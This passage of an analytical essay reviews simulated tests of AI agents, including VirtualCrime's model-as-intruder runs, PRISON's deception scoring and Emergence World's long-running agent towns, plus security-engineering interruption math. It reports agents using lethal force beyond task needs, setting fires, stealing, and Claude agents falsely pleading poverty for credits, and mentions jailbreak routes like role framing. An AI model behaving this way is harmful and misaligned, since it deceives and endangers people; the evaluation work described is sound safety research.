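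Both groups describe their worlds as deliberately simplified and don't claim that these worlds represent real deployments. Their results are useful evidence on how guards divide up their work, but not on whether a real receptionist would let the courier through.

### Deciding whether an action works

When a guard tries to stop somebody, the program can compute the outcome from physics and fixed rules. In the October arena, a defender that gets within 0.4 units of an intruder always stops it and is lost in the process. Anyone can check such a rule, and it gives the same result every time. But it doesn't cover actions the designer never listed, such as the courier wedging the corridor door open with a chair.

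Designers can also explain fixed rules incorrectly. In the July study, ramming an attacker earns 1 point and capturing one earns 2. In the model's instructions, a capture is worth "2.0 points more" than ramming, which would make it 3. Acharya and colleagues inserted the number automatically from the program's settings, so the mistake seems to be in the words around it. A model that took the instructions literally would overvalue captures.

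A probability table is useful when the physics is too complicated or unknown. The designer might decide that the receptionist notices a missing badge with probability 0.9 when the lobby is empty and 0.5 when there is a queue. The program finds the right row and draws a random number. The *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) describes a combat simulation that works like this, with tables that give the chance of a hit for each weapon at each distance. The manual comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre.

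Even with correct probabilities, the designer has to define success. The manual gives the example of a guard and an intruder firing at each other simultaneously, each with a 50% chance of hitting. If both miss, they fire again. The fight is equally likely to end with only the guard hitting, only the intruder hitting, or both hitting. Whitehead and colleagues count the third outcome as a win for the site because the intruder has been stopped, so the site wins two times in three. If the guard also had to survive, the site would win one time in three.

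A judge model can decide the outcome of the chair in the doorway, or of anything else the agent thinks of. It has some of the same faults as the human experts that security engineers sometimes consult. Whitehead and colleagues warn that expert judgement is hard to verify, that results can vary from site to site unless the same expert makes every estimate, and that when experts disagree there is no way to tell whether the result is valid. A designer can at least use the same judge model for every run. But if the judge gives the phone call a 0.7 chance of success, that number is still an opinion, even when the simulation uses it as a probability to draw the outcome at random.

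The judge also reads what the tested agent has written. An agent that describes its plan confidently might get a higher probability of success than one that describes the same plan plainly. Designers can test for this by submitting the same action in several wordings and comparing the probabilities.

VirtualCrime lets its judge set the odds for every action. A more cautious design would have the judge match the agent's free text to an action on the designer's list, and a rule or table would decide the outcome. If nothing on the list matched, the judge could still set the odds, and the program could mark those runs so that researchers can see how much of the score depends on them.

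Whichever method decides the outcome, the score should come from the simulator's own records. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked to kill?* (Habdank, 2026) does this for an agent that runs the life-support system of a simulated lunar habitat. It scores the agent's commands, the state of the equipment and the fate of the crew separately, because crew members can die without the agent having switched anything off, and the agent can restore the equipment before anybody dies. The agent shut down life support in 90 runs and restored it at least once in 45 of them. A score based only on the first command, or only on the final state, would have missed these reversals.

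For the courier, the equivalent records are whether he tried the corridor door, whether it opened, and whether the part reached the laboratory. A courier who tries the door and finds it locked has shown much the same inclination as one who gets through, so the attempt is better evidence of propensity than the delivery is. The delivery is better evidence of capability.

### Will the guards arrive in time?

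Security engineers have been estimating the odds of stopping an intruder for decades. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, presented a method simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. Its successors are still a good starting point for choosing the numbers in a simulated compound.

The calculation combines detection, delay and response. Detection means that a sensor is triggered or a person notices the intruder, and somebody confirms that the alarm is real. Delay is how long doors, walls and locks hold up the intruder after detection. Whitehead and colleagues do not count delay before detection, because no guards are on the way yet. Response time runs from the alarm until enough guards are in the right place.

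The main result is the probability of interruption, *P*<sub>I</sub>, which is the chance that the site detects the intruder early enough for the guards to arrive before he has finished. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), also from Sandia, defines it with the help of a critical detection point. This is the last place on the intruder's path where the time he still needs is longer than the guards' response time. Detection beyond that point comes too late and doesn't count. If *P*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of detection at point *i*, and *k* is the critical detection point, then

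*P*<sub>I</sub> = 1 − (1 − *P*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *P*<sub>*k*</sub>).

Suppose an intruder on the simulated site passes three detection points, where the chances of detection are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At these points he still needs 180, 120 and 40 seconds, respectively, to finish. If the guards respond in 100 seconds, they can reach him in time only if he is detected at one of the first two points. The chance that both miss him is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the probability of interruption, *P*<sub>I</sub>, is 0.85. If the guards need 150 seconds, only detection at the first point gives them enough time, and *P*<sub>I</sub> falls to 0.50.

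| Guards' response time | Detection points that count | Probability of interruption | Intruder finishes without interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 seconds | All three | 0.985 | 1.5% |
| 40 to 120 seconds | First two | 0.85 | 15% |
| 120 to 180 seconds | First only | 0.50 | 50% |
| Over 180 seconds | None | 0 | 100% |

The last column is a concern for AI evaluations because an agent that plays the intruder and acts identically in every run will succeed 15% of the time with one response time and 50% with the other. If the designer of an invented site guessed how fast the guards respond, that guess may account for a more than threefold difference in the agent's apparent skill. The training course requires analysts to use detection and delay values from the actual site, but an invented company has no actual site to measure. The designer can still test several response times and publish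 all the results.

The table also has an unrealistically sudden drop: guards who take 119 seconds give the site a *P*<sub>I</sub> of 0.85, and guards who take 121 seconds give it 0.50. The simple calculation treats every time as fixed, whereas the full EASI method lets times vary around an average in a bell-shaped curve. If the response time averages 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 30, the guards beat the 180-second deadline 99.6% of the time, the 120-second deadline 74.8% and the 40-second deadline 2.3%. The chances that the first, second or third point is the first to detect the intruder are 0.5, 0.35 and 0.135. Multiplying each chance by the matching percentage and adding the results gives a *P*<sub>I</sub> of about 0.76. With an average of 150 seconds and the same standard deviation, it is about 0.48. Letting times vary removes the sudden drop, but *P*<sub>I</sub> still depends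 heavily on the assumed response time.

Alarm messages can also fail to reach the guards, so the *EASI Model* appendix to the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* multiplies the probability of detection by the probability that the message gets through. If the guards' radio works nine times out of ten, the first two detection probabilities fall to 0.45 and 0.63. With fixed times and a 100-second response, *P*<sub>I</sub> drops from 0.85 to about 0.80.

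The probability of neutralisation, *P*<sub>N</sub>, is the chance that guards who interrupt the intruder then stop him, whether he surrenders, flees or loses a fight. Multiplying it by the probability of interruption, *P*<sub>I</sub>, gives the effectiveness of the site's protection, *P*<sub>E</sub> = *P*<sub>I</sub> × *P*<sub>N</sub>. If *P*<sub>N</sub> were 0.8, the site with the faster guards would stop the intruder 68% of the time and the site with the slower guards 40%. When a site has several possible paths, its effectiveness is that of the path with the lowest *P*<sub>E</sub>.

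This multiplication is easy to misuse. The slides of the International Training Course use the term "now-discredited" for the practice of multiplying a *P*<sub>I</sub> from a path model by a *P*<sub>N</sub> from a separate, crude model based mainly on numbers, weapons and arrival times. The course used this shortcut only because students had no time for anything better. Both probabilities should describe the same scenario. For example, guards who reach the server room with two seconds to spare may arrive one at a time and be less able to stop anybody. Analysts in the field therefore write a detailed scenario and simulate all of it, as a simulated compound does.

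A compound whose staff can talk also violates an assumption behind *P*<sub>I</sub>. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.3 is correct only if the detection points fail independently. Suppose the courier convinces the receptionist that he has an appointment, and the receptionist radios the guard to expect him. If the guard always trusts the receptionist, the first failure causes the second, and the chance that both miss the courier is 0.5 rather than 0.15, even with the faster guards. The simple formula can't represent this, but a simulation can if its receptionist and guards share information as real ones would.

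The calculation is still useful as a baseline. Before testing any agent, the designer can send a scripted intruder along the path several hundred times. With fixed times and a 100-second response, the intruder should finish uninterrupted in about 15% of runs. If he doesn't, there is probably a mistake in the program. The script's success rate then serves as a benchmark for the agent. An agent that succeeds in 40% of runs has done much better than the script if the guards take 100 seconds, but worse if they take 150.

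## The case for casting the model as the intruder

A scripted intruder walks the same path whatever the guards do. If a language model plays the role instead, the intruder can wait, turn back, or try talking to the receptionist. People who favour this approach want to know how much a model could help someone planning a crime. They think the best way to find out is to have the model play the criminal, put guards in its way, and measure what it achieves.

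The more common safety test is to request something harmful and see whether the model refuses. *LJ-Bench*, for example, tests models on a wide range of illegal requests, classified with the help of American model legislation and Californian law. A refusal is reassuring about that request, but a determined criminal would probably try again. He could tell the model that it is playing a role, split the task into harmless-looking questions, or use a model with its safeguards removed. Qin, Lian and colleagues found in *Knowing-but-Doing* that malicious personas made models more likely to comply with unsafe requests. Even an accurate refusal rate doesn't measure how much damage a model could do when it complies.

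Carrying out an intrusion depends on skills that a single answer can't reveal. A plan for getting past a building's guard may read well but fail at the first locked door. A model playing the intruder has to notice that the guard has changed his routine, remember what it told the receptionist, and know when to abandon the plan. It can demonstrate these skills only over many turns in a simulation that responds to its actions. Assigning the role also gives every model the same starting point, so differences in the results should reflect skill rather than willingness to volunteer. Security engineers reason similarly about buildings when they assume that there is an intruder and ask whether the site would stop him.

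I find no conflict between this and the demand for more propensity tests.

*PropensityBench* argues that static audits of capability are not enough and calls for such tests. A test that gives the model a hostile role and has guards respond to its actions still measures capability, but it is not static.

### How VirtualCrime works

VirtualCrime is the fullest published attempt to put this argument into practice. Its 11 maps include the robotics company, a hospital, a prison, a ship and a shopping mall. Each map has about seven NPCs, including police officers or guards who try to stop the attacker. Tang and colleagues combined the maps with 13 criminal objectives to make 40 tasks in four categories: harm to people, violent property crime, nonviolent property crime, and disruption of public order or technical systems. The robotics company has four tasks, one of which is data theft.

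The program stores the world state as JSON, a structured text format that both code and language models can read. Every place, person and object has a fixed description, a history, and a list of what an onlooker could currently observe. In the courier's building, the guard's history would include his private suspicion, and the list of what an onlooker could observe would include his stare. The file also holds the time, the weather, and true-or-false flags for progress towards the goal and for events that end the run, such as the attacker's capture.

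The attacker leads a team of up to four people, who can each move along at most one connection per turn. It sees only what is observable in the places its team occupies. It keeps notes on what has happened and what it plans to do, and shortens them every turn, so a careless summary can lose a detail it needs later.

Before setting the odds, the judge model works through eight checks. It determines whether the people and objects exist, whether time and distance allow the action, whether the method is concrete, and whether the action fits what has already happened. It also considers security measures, the skills of the person acting, and any relationships the plan relies on. Under the eighth check, it must go by the state of the world and ignore its moral views and the attacker's assertions. This should give some protection against an attacker that merely describes its plans confidently.

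The judge also classifies each turn as risky or routine. A risky turn can end in anything from full success to a failure with serious consequences. A routine turn, such as walking somewhere or watching, can only succeed fully, succeed partly or prove impossible.

Once the program has drawn an outcome, another language model, the world manager, updates the world in four stages. Suppose the courier drops his parcel in the lobby. The world manager first records the direct effects by advancing the clock and adding the noise to the lobby's history. It then decides whether to start or end a prepared event, such as a power cut. Next, the NPCs react or continue their routines, and the guard in the corridor may come to look. Finally, the world manager determines what the attacker can now see and hear, and updates the flags.

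Each turn takes at least seven model calls: two for the attacker, one for the judge and four for the world manager. A full run of 60 turns takes at least 420 calls, but a run stops early if the attacker reaches no new checkpoint for 30 turns.

### Why successful turns don't add up to successful crimes

Tang and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 and gave each model three attempts at every task, for a total of 960 runs. In the latest version of the study, from August 2026, the models avoided failure in 73% to 88% of their turns, depending on the model, but completed the task in only 14% to 71% of runs.

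Part of the explanation is that routine turns count as successes. Suppose a run has 14 routine turns and six risky steps that each succeed 60% of the time. On average, the attacker avoids failure in 88% of the 20 turns. But if a single failure ended the run, it would complete all six steps only 5% of the time (0.6 to the sixth power). If it could retry each failed step once, it would complete them about 35% of the time, although the share of turns without a failure would fall slightly, to about 85%. The per-turn figure is therefore a poor measure of how often the attacker wins.

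Ranking the models by turns doesn't even put them in the right order, since across the eight models that ranking has zero correlation with the ranking by completed tasks. The table shows six of the models. The first two columns each give the average probability of avoiding failure that one judge model assigned to the same sample of turns. The last column gives the share of the 40 tasks that each model completed at least once in three attempts, according to the first version of the study.

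| Attacker | Turns, judged by Doubao 1.6 | Turns, judged by GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3% | 76.2% | 95% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 85.1% | 75.6% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4% | 72.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 78.6% | 66.1% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.4% | 61.3% | 90% |

DeepSeek-R1 performed worst of the eight models on individual turns but completed 36 of the 40 tasks at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed better on individual turns but completed 13 tasks. This may be because a model that takes risks fails more turns but finishes more tasks than one that mostly walks around and watches.

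The table also helps to explain why success rates look much lower in the latest version, even though the models didn't get worse. The first version reported 95% for Doubao 1.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, counting a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded. The latest version gives 71% and 62%, counting every run separately. The first version also contained these single-run rates, as 70.8% and 61.7%.

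These figures are consistent with each other. If a model succeeds 61.7% of the time and its three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.383³, or about 94%. The best-of-three rate is more useful when an intruder can retry without consequences. For a guarded site, the single-run rate is usually more relevant, because an intruder who is caught can't try again.

The same distinction matters for the comparison with humans. Three AI researchers each played 19 of the 40 tasks once. According to the first version, at least one of them succeeded in five of those tasks (26.3%). Between five and 15 of their 57 attempts therefore succeeded, a single-run rate of 9% to 26%. The best models did far better, but the weakest model's 14% falls within the human range. The participants were not criminals or security experts, and they played fewer than half the tasks, so their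 results are a rough reference point at most.

### Harm that the task did not require

A model that completes a theft without hurting anybody is less alarming than one that attacks a guard to do it. The first version of VirtualCrime counted runs in which an NPC was harmed. Doubao 1.6 had 26 such runs and succeeded in 20, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 24 and succeeded in a third, so violence did not reliably lead to success. But the count depended on whether the judge ruled that an attack succeeded, and it did not distinguish harm in a theft from harm in an assassination, where harm is the objective.

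In the latest version, Tang and colleagues use a better measure, which limits each objective to the most force against people and the most damage to property that carrying it out directly would need. Theft normally needs neither, and robbery needs some force but not lethal force. A program then searches the attacker's descriptions of its actions for signs that it went over either limit. An attempted killing counts even if the simulation prevents it, which makes sense for a measure of what the model was prepared to do.

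Attackers exceeded the limits in 133 of the 960 runs, or 13.9%. These runs covered 90 of the 320 combinations of model and task. The worst excess was lethal force in 19 of the 90, non-lethal force in 24, limited property damage in 42, and catastrophic damage, such as fire or explosion, in five.

The excess also varied between runs. It occurred in only one of three runs in 53 of the 90 combinations, and in all three in just six. Running each task once would have caught about 44 of the 90 on average, so a model that shows restraint in one run may not do so in the next.

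The program finds these cases by searching for keywords, with rules to exclude acts that the attacker only pretends or plans to carry out. It performed well against 1,198 labelled turns. Measured by whole runs, 94.3% of those it flagged were correct, and it found 95.2% of those it should have found. Correcting the errors changed no model's rate by more than 2.5 percentage points.

The measure comes closer to propensity than anything else in VirtualCrime, because the task sets the goal but leaves the means to the model. It isn't a pure measure, though, because the attacker's instructions ask it to use few turns and require it to propose harmful actions. Some of the excess violence may therefore reflect obedience or haste rather than preference. Repeating the runs without those two instructions would help show how much.

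### A scripted test for comparison

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PRISON*, studied similar behaviour without building a simulated world. They adapted ten crime films into 60 scenarios, changing names, identities and places until none of the models could recognise the source. A model plays one character for five turns of dialogue, writing both its private thoughts and what it says aloud.

Another model, GPT-4o, then labels every spoken sentence for five traits: false statements, framing somebody else, psychological manipulation, faked emotion, and excuses for immoral behaviour. All eight models, which date from before mid-2025, showed at least one trait in more than half their sentences. The labelling seems reasonable, since human reviewers found it 91.6% accurate and GPT-4o found the traits in only 0.48% of cases when the scenarios were harmless.

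Unlike VirtualCrime, *PRISON* compares how models behave with and without an explicit instruction to commit or conceal a crime. Half of the conditions include the instruction, and the other half give the character only the story and the current situation. In most models, the instruction raised the share of sentences with criminal traits by only about five percentage points. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that models produce such behaviour without being told to.

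But the story prompts the model to lie, much as an instruction would. A character who has something to hide will probably lie about it, and a model that made him confess immediately might just be portraying him badly. The result is better evidence of how models write guilty characters than of how they would behave as couriers.

The two tests also measure different kinds of success. In the version of *PRISON* published in 2026, Wu and colleagues define criminal potential as the risk of producing behaviour, such as deception, that could facilitate unlawful activity. *PRISON* doesn't determine whether a lie works, so a hopeless excuse counts the same as a brilliant one, whereas in VirtualCrime a hopeless excuse should get the attacker arrested. *PRISON* is also short. With explicit instructions, the share of GPT-4o's sentences that showed a criminal trait fell from 60% in the first turn to 36%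 in the fifth and last, too few turns to show whether the decline would continue.

*PRISON* also tests models as detectives, which is its most relevant part for a simulated compound. Models that saw only part of the scenario and none of the private thoughts had to label the same sentences as GPT-4o, and they matched its labels exactly in 44% of cases. A sentence can have several labels, so a model could recognize deception without matching exactly. Even so, nearly all of the models missed many false statements, and several found fewer than half. A receptionist run by a model like these might be much easier to fool than a human one.

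VirtualCrime has a related problem. Its judge has to predict whether a person would believe the attacker's story, even though it has information showing that the story is false. This prediction affects many runs because deception is the attackers' strongest skill. In the first version, two annotating models rated the attackers' skills from 1 to 5. Qwen3-Max reached the top level for deception in 25.2% of runs, while no model reached that level for technical sophistication in as many as 3.5%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the main risk from current models is social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. That may be right, but a text-based simulation also gives models more opportunity to talk than to use technical skills such as lock-picking.

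### How far the judge can be trusted

Doubao 1.6 was the judge and world manager in all 960 runs, and it was also the most successful attacker. Anyone sceptical of judge models will find this suspicious, and Tang and colleagues offer several checks in response.

They first asked two people with graduate-level education to rate about 200 important turns from 1 to 5. The judge's outcome distributions averaged 4.30 and the world manager's updates 4.57. These ratings are good evidence that the simulation is coherent, but weaker evidence that the probabilities are correct, because a reader would probably find a 50% chance of fooling the receptionist as plausible as a 70% chance.

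Three other models then judged about 400 of the same turns. The judges ranked the eight attackers similarly, with correlations between pairs of judges of 0.86 to 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judges also did not favour related models. If anything, Doubao 1.6 slightly underrated its own turns, scoring them 3.3 percentage points above its average for all attackers, while the other three judges scored them 4.1 points above theirs.

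These checks are fairly good evidence against favouritism in single turns. They don't show that the ranking by completed tasks is right, since it is unrelated to the ranking by single turns. Doubao might also have an advantage that comparing single turns wouldn't detect, such as following a world more easily when another copy of Doubao has written it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly as well without any such advantage, so the advantage probably doesn't fully explain Doubao's result.

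Complete runs under a different judge would be a better test, but there are only 140 with Gemini 3 Flash and 63 with GPT-5.4. They cover seven of the eight attackers, with one run per task. GPT-5.4 therefore judged only nine runs per attacker, so one lucky outcome changes an attacker's success rate by 11 percentage points. Tang and colleagues also chose these tasks partly because the tasks had separated the attackers under Doubao, which makes them a poor sample for estimating overall success.

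The judges also disagree about how hard the world is. On the turns that all four assessed, the average chance of avoiding failure was 81.8% according to Doubao 1.6 and 71.4% according to GPT-5.4. If a task required ten turns without a failure, the attacker would succeed 13% of the time under Doubao and 3% under GPT-5.4. Real runs are easier than this because many failures have minor consequences, but a stricter judge could still lower every success rate considerably without changing the ranking. The results are therefore more useful for comparing attackers than for estimating how often any of them would succeed.

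### Reluctant criminals

The case for assigning a hostile role depends on the role removing the model's reluctance. Tang and colleagues report that all eight models accepted the role and produced detailed plans, though this doesn't show that the models tried equally hard. Telling the models to misbehave is not a flaw in the study, because Tang and colleagues don't claim to test whether a model would choose crime on its own.

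The results suggest that some models scored low for reasons other than ability. In the first version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed none of the ten tasks that involved harm to people and GPT-5 completed two, while Doubao 1.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each completed nine. Every model except Sonnet completed more than half of the non-violent property tasks. Sonnet is unlikely to be so much less able than Haiku, a smaller model from the same company, and Tang and colleagues suggest that stronger safety training held back both Sonnet and GPT-5.

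If they are right, the success rate reflects both skill and willingness, which the assigned role was supposed to prevent. Yi, Jiang and colleagues, in *Too Good to be Bad*, start from a similar suspicion that safety training conflicts with playing a villain convincingly. This is compatible with the finding that malicious personas increase unsafe compliance, because a hostile role may make a model behave worse than usual but still not as badly as the role demands.

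A designer could tell reluctance from lack of skill by giving the model an honest reason to do the same things. The agent might play a security tester the company hired to reach the server room, with the same guards, doors and deadline. If Sonnet did well as a tester and badly as a thief, its low score as a thief would reflect reluctance. If it did badly as both, it would probably lack the skill. Somebody who stole the model and trained away its reluctance would have something closer to the tester, so a cautious site owner should worry about the tester's score.

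Tang and colleagues also examined the models' attitude to their crimes by questioning them after the runs. They showed a model three actions from the record of a run and asked whether it had produced them, and whether it had decided on them itself or followed a user's explicit instructions. In some conditions they claimed that the simulation had corresponded to a real situation and that a user had carried out the plans, and sometimes that investigators had collected evidence. In another version they added a rule for deciding whether the user or the model was responsible. In a third question, they asked whether the model believed the claim about real events.

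The claims changed some models' answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is an extreme case. Without any claim that the events were real, it refused or gave no valid answer 91.8% of the time when asked which actions had occurred. When told that the events were real, it never gave a valid answer. It reacted the same way to records of other models' crimes, so it wasn't protecting itself in particular, and the claim seems to have been enough to stop it from answering.

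The question about responsibility is also less clear than the scoring suggests. Tang and colleagues treat "decided autonomously" as the answer that matches the record. The model did choose the individual actions, but the researchers had assigned it the crime. A model that blames the instructions therefore has a reasonable case, and not every such answer is an evasion. The models were questioned after the run, so their answers can't show whether they would have acted differently if they had believed during the run that the events were real.

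### What the "conservative bound" covers

Tang and colleagues describe their results as a conservative bound on the models' criminal capability. This is reasonable in terms of how hard they pushed the models, which were commercially available and ran with a fixed set of instructions. Someone who retrained a model, gave it better tools or spent weeks refining the instructions might well get it to do more. Sonnet and GPT-5 also showed signs of reluctance, which suggests they could have done more than they did.

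A score of 71% is a lower bound on what the model can achieve in VirtualCrime with Doubao as the judge, but not on how often it would succeed at a real robotics company. Real-world success also depends on whether the simulated world is as difficult as the real one, and pushing the model harder does not settle this. If real guards are twice as observant as the simulated ones, a model could be more skilled than its score suggests and still fail more often outside the simulation.

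The lack of physical detail adds to the uncertainty, because maps without distances or lines of sight could make a site either easier or harder to enter. Tang and colleagues concede that text can't reproduce the physical detail of a real site, but argue that it still brings out criminal strategies and worrying patterns of behaviour. They call for later tests in more realistic worlds that include images. Their argument is convincing for strategies, because a model that thinks of exploiting an official's fear of blame has shown it can come up with that idea, even if the map has no distances. It is much less convincing for success rates, which depend on whether the strategy works in time.

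The obvious improvement for a company testing its own site is to keep the hostile role and, where possible, replace the judge's guesses with measured times and fixed rules.

Such a test would also need newer models as attackers. No one seems to have rerun VirtualCrime with models from 2026, and the study uses newer models only as judges and annotators. The old results are a poor guide to how newer models would do as attackers, because more capable models were not always more successful at crime. GPT-5 completed fewer tasks than GPT-4.1, and Sonnet 4.5 fewer than Haiku 4.5. If reluctance explains those low scores, a newer model could do much better or much worse, depending on how its developer trained it to respond to the role.

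## The case for long-running simulated towns

A run of VirtualCrime lasts at most 60 turns, and the attacker meets every guard as a stranger. A real courier might visit the same building every weekday for months. By the third week, the receptionist knows his name, the guard no longer checks his badge, and the courier knows when the corridor is empty. Whether he takes advantage of this may depend on how the staff have treated him and what he has seen other couriers get away with.

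*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares most tests of AI agents to exams, with one task, a clean environment and a score within hours. An agent at work may run for weeks, often alongside agents its owner doesn't control. It relies on notes it wrote earlier, so a small mistake or a quarrel can affect what it does days later. Alliances take time to form, and an agent has to meet others repeatedly before it can pick up their habits. If these processes matter, an agent could pass many one-hour tests and still behave badly after days of continuous work.

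The idea goes back to Generative Agents, a 2023 Stanford University project that simulated a town called Smallville. Its agents recorded their experiences, scored them for importance and periodically drew general conclusions from them. Smallville ran for up to seven simulated days with a single model. Akkil and colleagues at the start-up Emergence AI wanted a town that could run for much longer and mix models from several companies.

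### Five copies of one town

The town has more than 40 locations, including a library, a town hall and a police station. Its clock and weather follow New York's, and the agents can read live news and search the internet. Each agent has a role, a personality and three kinds of memory: a timestamped record of events, a diary, and notes on how much it trusts each of the other agents. Agents act through more than 120 tools, commands that the program carries out. Many tools work only in one place, so an agent has to walk to the library to do research. If 70% of the agents vote for a proposal, they can change the constitution, redistribute money or permanently remove an agent.

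An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also steal up to ten credits at a time from somebody nearby, punch people or set buildings on fire. Emergence labelled these acts as crimes in the instructions or tool descriptions, but the program still lets agents commit them.

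Emergence AI ran five copies of the town for 15 days, each with the same ten roles. In four of them, a single model ran every agent. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The crime counts in the table are successful punches, thefts and fires. Most of the counts come from the company's blog post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Other results |
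|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Crime was still rising on the last day |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Everyone died within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Nobody voted, and everyone died within seven days |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | Two Gemini agents committed most of the crimes |

Press reports give different numbers for the Gemini town, but they are compatible. Verdict reported 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts, which account for 618 of the 683 crimes. The other 65 are presumably thefts, although nobody seems to have published that figure. One sentence in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* mistakenly attributes all 683 crimes to one agent, but the total covers all ten.

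The exact crime totals for the mixed town are unreliable. The blog post reports 352 crimes and the paper reports 237. The paper also attributes 28 fires to one agent, Flora, in a table but 56 in the text. Emergence explains neither discrepancy. Still, miscounting is unlikely to explain the difference between no crimes and several hundred.

Extinction in these towns is at least partly a failure to manage a budget, which shows a lack of capability rather than a propensity for crime. Agents die only when their energy runs out or the others vote to remove them, so the Grok agents did not die simply from fighting. One of them announced that it was dying and begged for credits while it held about 15, and it never recharged. The GPT-5-mini agents died in much the same way, with almost no violence. Emergence also used the "non-reasoning" version of Grok, which answers without working through the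 problem first, and this may have made planning harder.

### What a shorter test would have missed

Most of the differences between the towns appeared early. The Grok agents were punching each other within hours. Akkil and colleagues say each town's general outcome was essentially fixed within the first week, and they hope this will let operators predict trouble in time to prevent it. But the early divergence also weakens their argument for long tests, because three days would have been enough to identify the two violent towns.

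The Claude agents provide better evidence for running simulations longer. In their own town, some of them told one neighbour after another that they had no credits left and would soon shut down, and asked each for a credit, but the town's ledger showed that they still had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues had another model flag possible deception, checked the flags against the records, and confirmed 18 of these false pleas, more than in any other town. The first flags date from the tenth day, so a week-long test would probably have missed them.

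The count of eighteen overstates the number of schemes, since one lie told to five neighbours counts five times. It is also unclear whether the agents knew that lying was against the rules. Emergence lists deception among its prohibitions, but its published instructions and founding constitution do not forbid it.

The other late development was in the mixed town. Flora, a Gemini agent, burned down the library twice and the home of Kade, one of the two Claude agents. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent committed none. In the all-Claude town, the agent with Kade's role committed no offences.

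Emergence AI concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours, and that safety is a property of the whole ecosystem rather than of the model. One quarrel isn't much evidence for this. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the all-Claude town, so the same model may have responded to a provocation it had not met before. An experimenter could check by placing a scripted arsonist in a town of Claude agents. If the agents robbed only the arsonist, they would be retaliating, but if they started robbing bystanders, the bad norms would have spread. An employer might worry about either result, and a test of a single agent would not reveal them.

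The Grok agents' behaviour differed more between towns. Crimes made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of more law-abiding neighbours. However, Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, and Emergence didn't rotate the models through the roles, so the roles themselves may explain part of the difference.

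Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. The blog post dates the plateau to when seven of the ten agents died, which offers a simpler explanation. Flora and Mira, both Gemini agents, had committed 216 of the 237 crimes the paper counted. According to Verdict, one agent voted to remove itself and its partner after the two had committed arson.

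The blog post identifies that agent as Mira and presents the vote as voluntary self-termination, quoting Mira's diary on the motive. The vote is in the records, but the diary is weaker evidence of why Mira cast it. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, a log of another long-running group of agents, comes with a warning to treat an agent's account of events as a claim and check it against the screenshots.

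### Does an arson tool invite arson?

Emergence's agents had a list of available actions that included arson. An office worker could also start a fire, but no employer lists arson as an option. The tool's description reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This reads like a stage direction, and a model trained on many stories might treat it as a cue to start a fire.

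The instructions do more to encourage punching. Each agent has to maintain an influence score, and the suggested ways of raising it include punching and intimidating people, although the next sentence says that physical violence is criminal. The agents also read that the city rewards action. The conflict mediator's role description recommends physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist's says "Take what you can". An agent that punches somebody may therefore be playing the role it was given, much like the guilty characters in *PRISON*.

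The menu can't be the whole explanation, because every town had the same tools, roles and instructions. The Claude agents committed no listed crimes in their town, and the GPT-5-mini agents committed two in theirs. The Gemini agents set 111 fires, though the published instructions include no reward for arson. I think the menu raised the number of punches but didn't cause the difference between the models.

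Emergence deliberately included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. It could measure their effect by rerunning the town so that agents no longer gain influence by punching. It could also replace the arson tool with a box of matches and let agents describe what they do with it. If the fires stopped, offering arson as a ready-made tool would have caused most of them.

The menu of tools also determines what counts as a crime. The Claude town has no recorded crimes but the worst record for confirmed lies, which don't count as crimes because lying needs no special tool. Similarly, a designer who counted only attempts to open the corridor door would miss a courier who talked the receptionist into opening it.

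Survival pressure is another possible cause. Agents need credits for energy, and theft is the only listed crime that earns credits. But theft seems to account for less than a tenth of the crimes in the Gemini town, where all ten agents survived. The need for energy is a more plausible motive for the Claude agents' lies. Every town had the same energy rules, so the published results can't show how any of the models would behave without them. It would be easy to add a town with free energy to test this.

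It is also uncertain which differences between the models would recur. Emergence says it ran each configuration several times and the general pattern held, but it doesn't give the number of runs, and it published figures from only one run of each. The models were also unevenly matched. OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's were cheap, fast versions, while Anthropic's was Sonnet rather than the smaller Haiku.

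Akkil and colleagues say explicitly that they are not ranking models or making causal claims. Much of the coverage left out this caution. Fortune (2026) described the towns as governed by Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, without distinguishing the cheaper versions from the companies' best. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), treats the deaths of the simulated agents as harm to communities. It also describes Gemini as having "maintained order", although Gemini's town had 683 crimes.

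### Shocks in the second experiment

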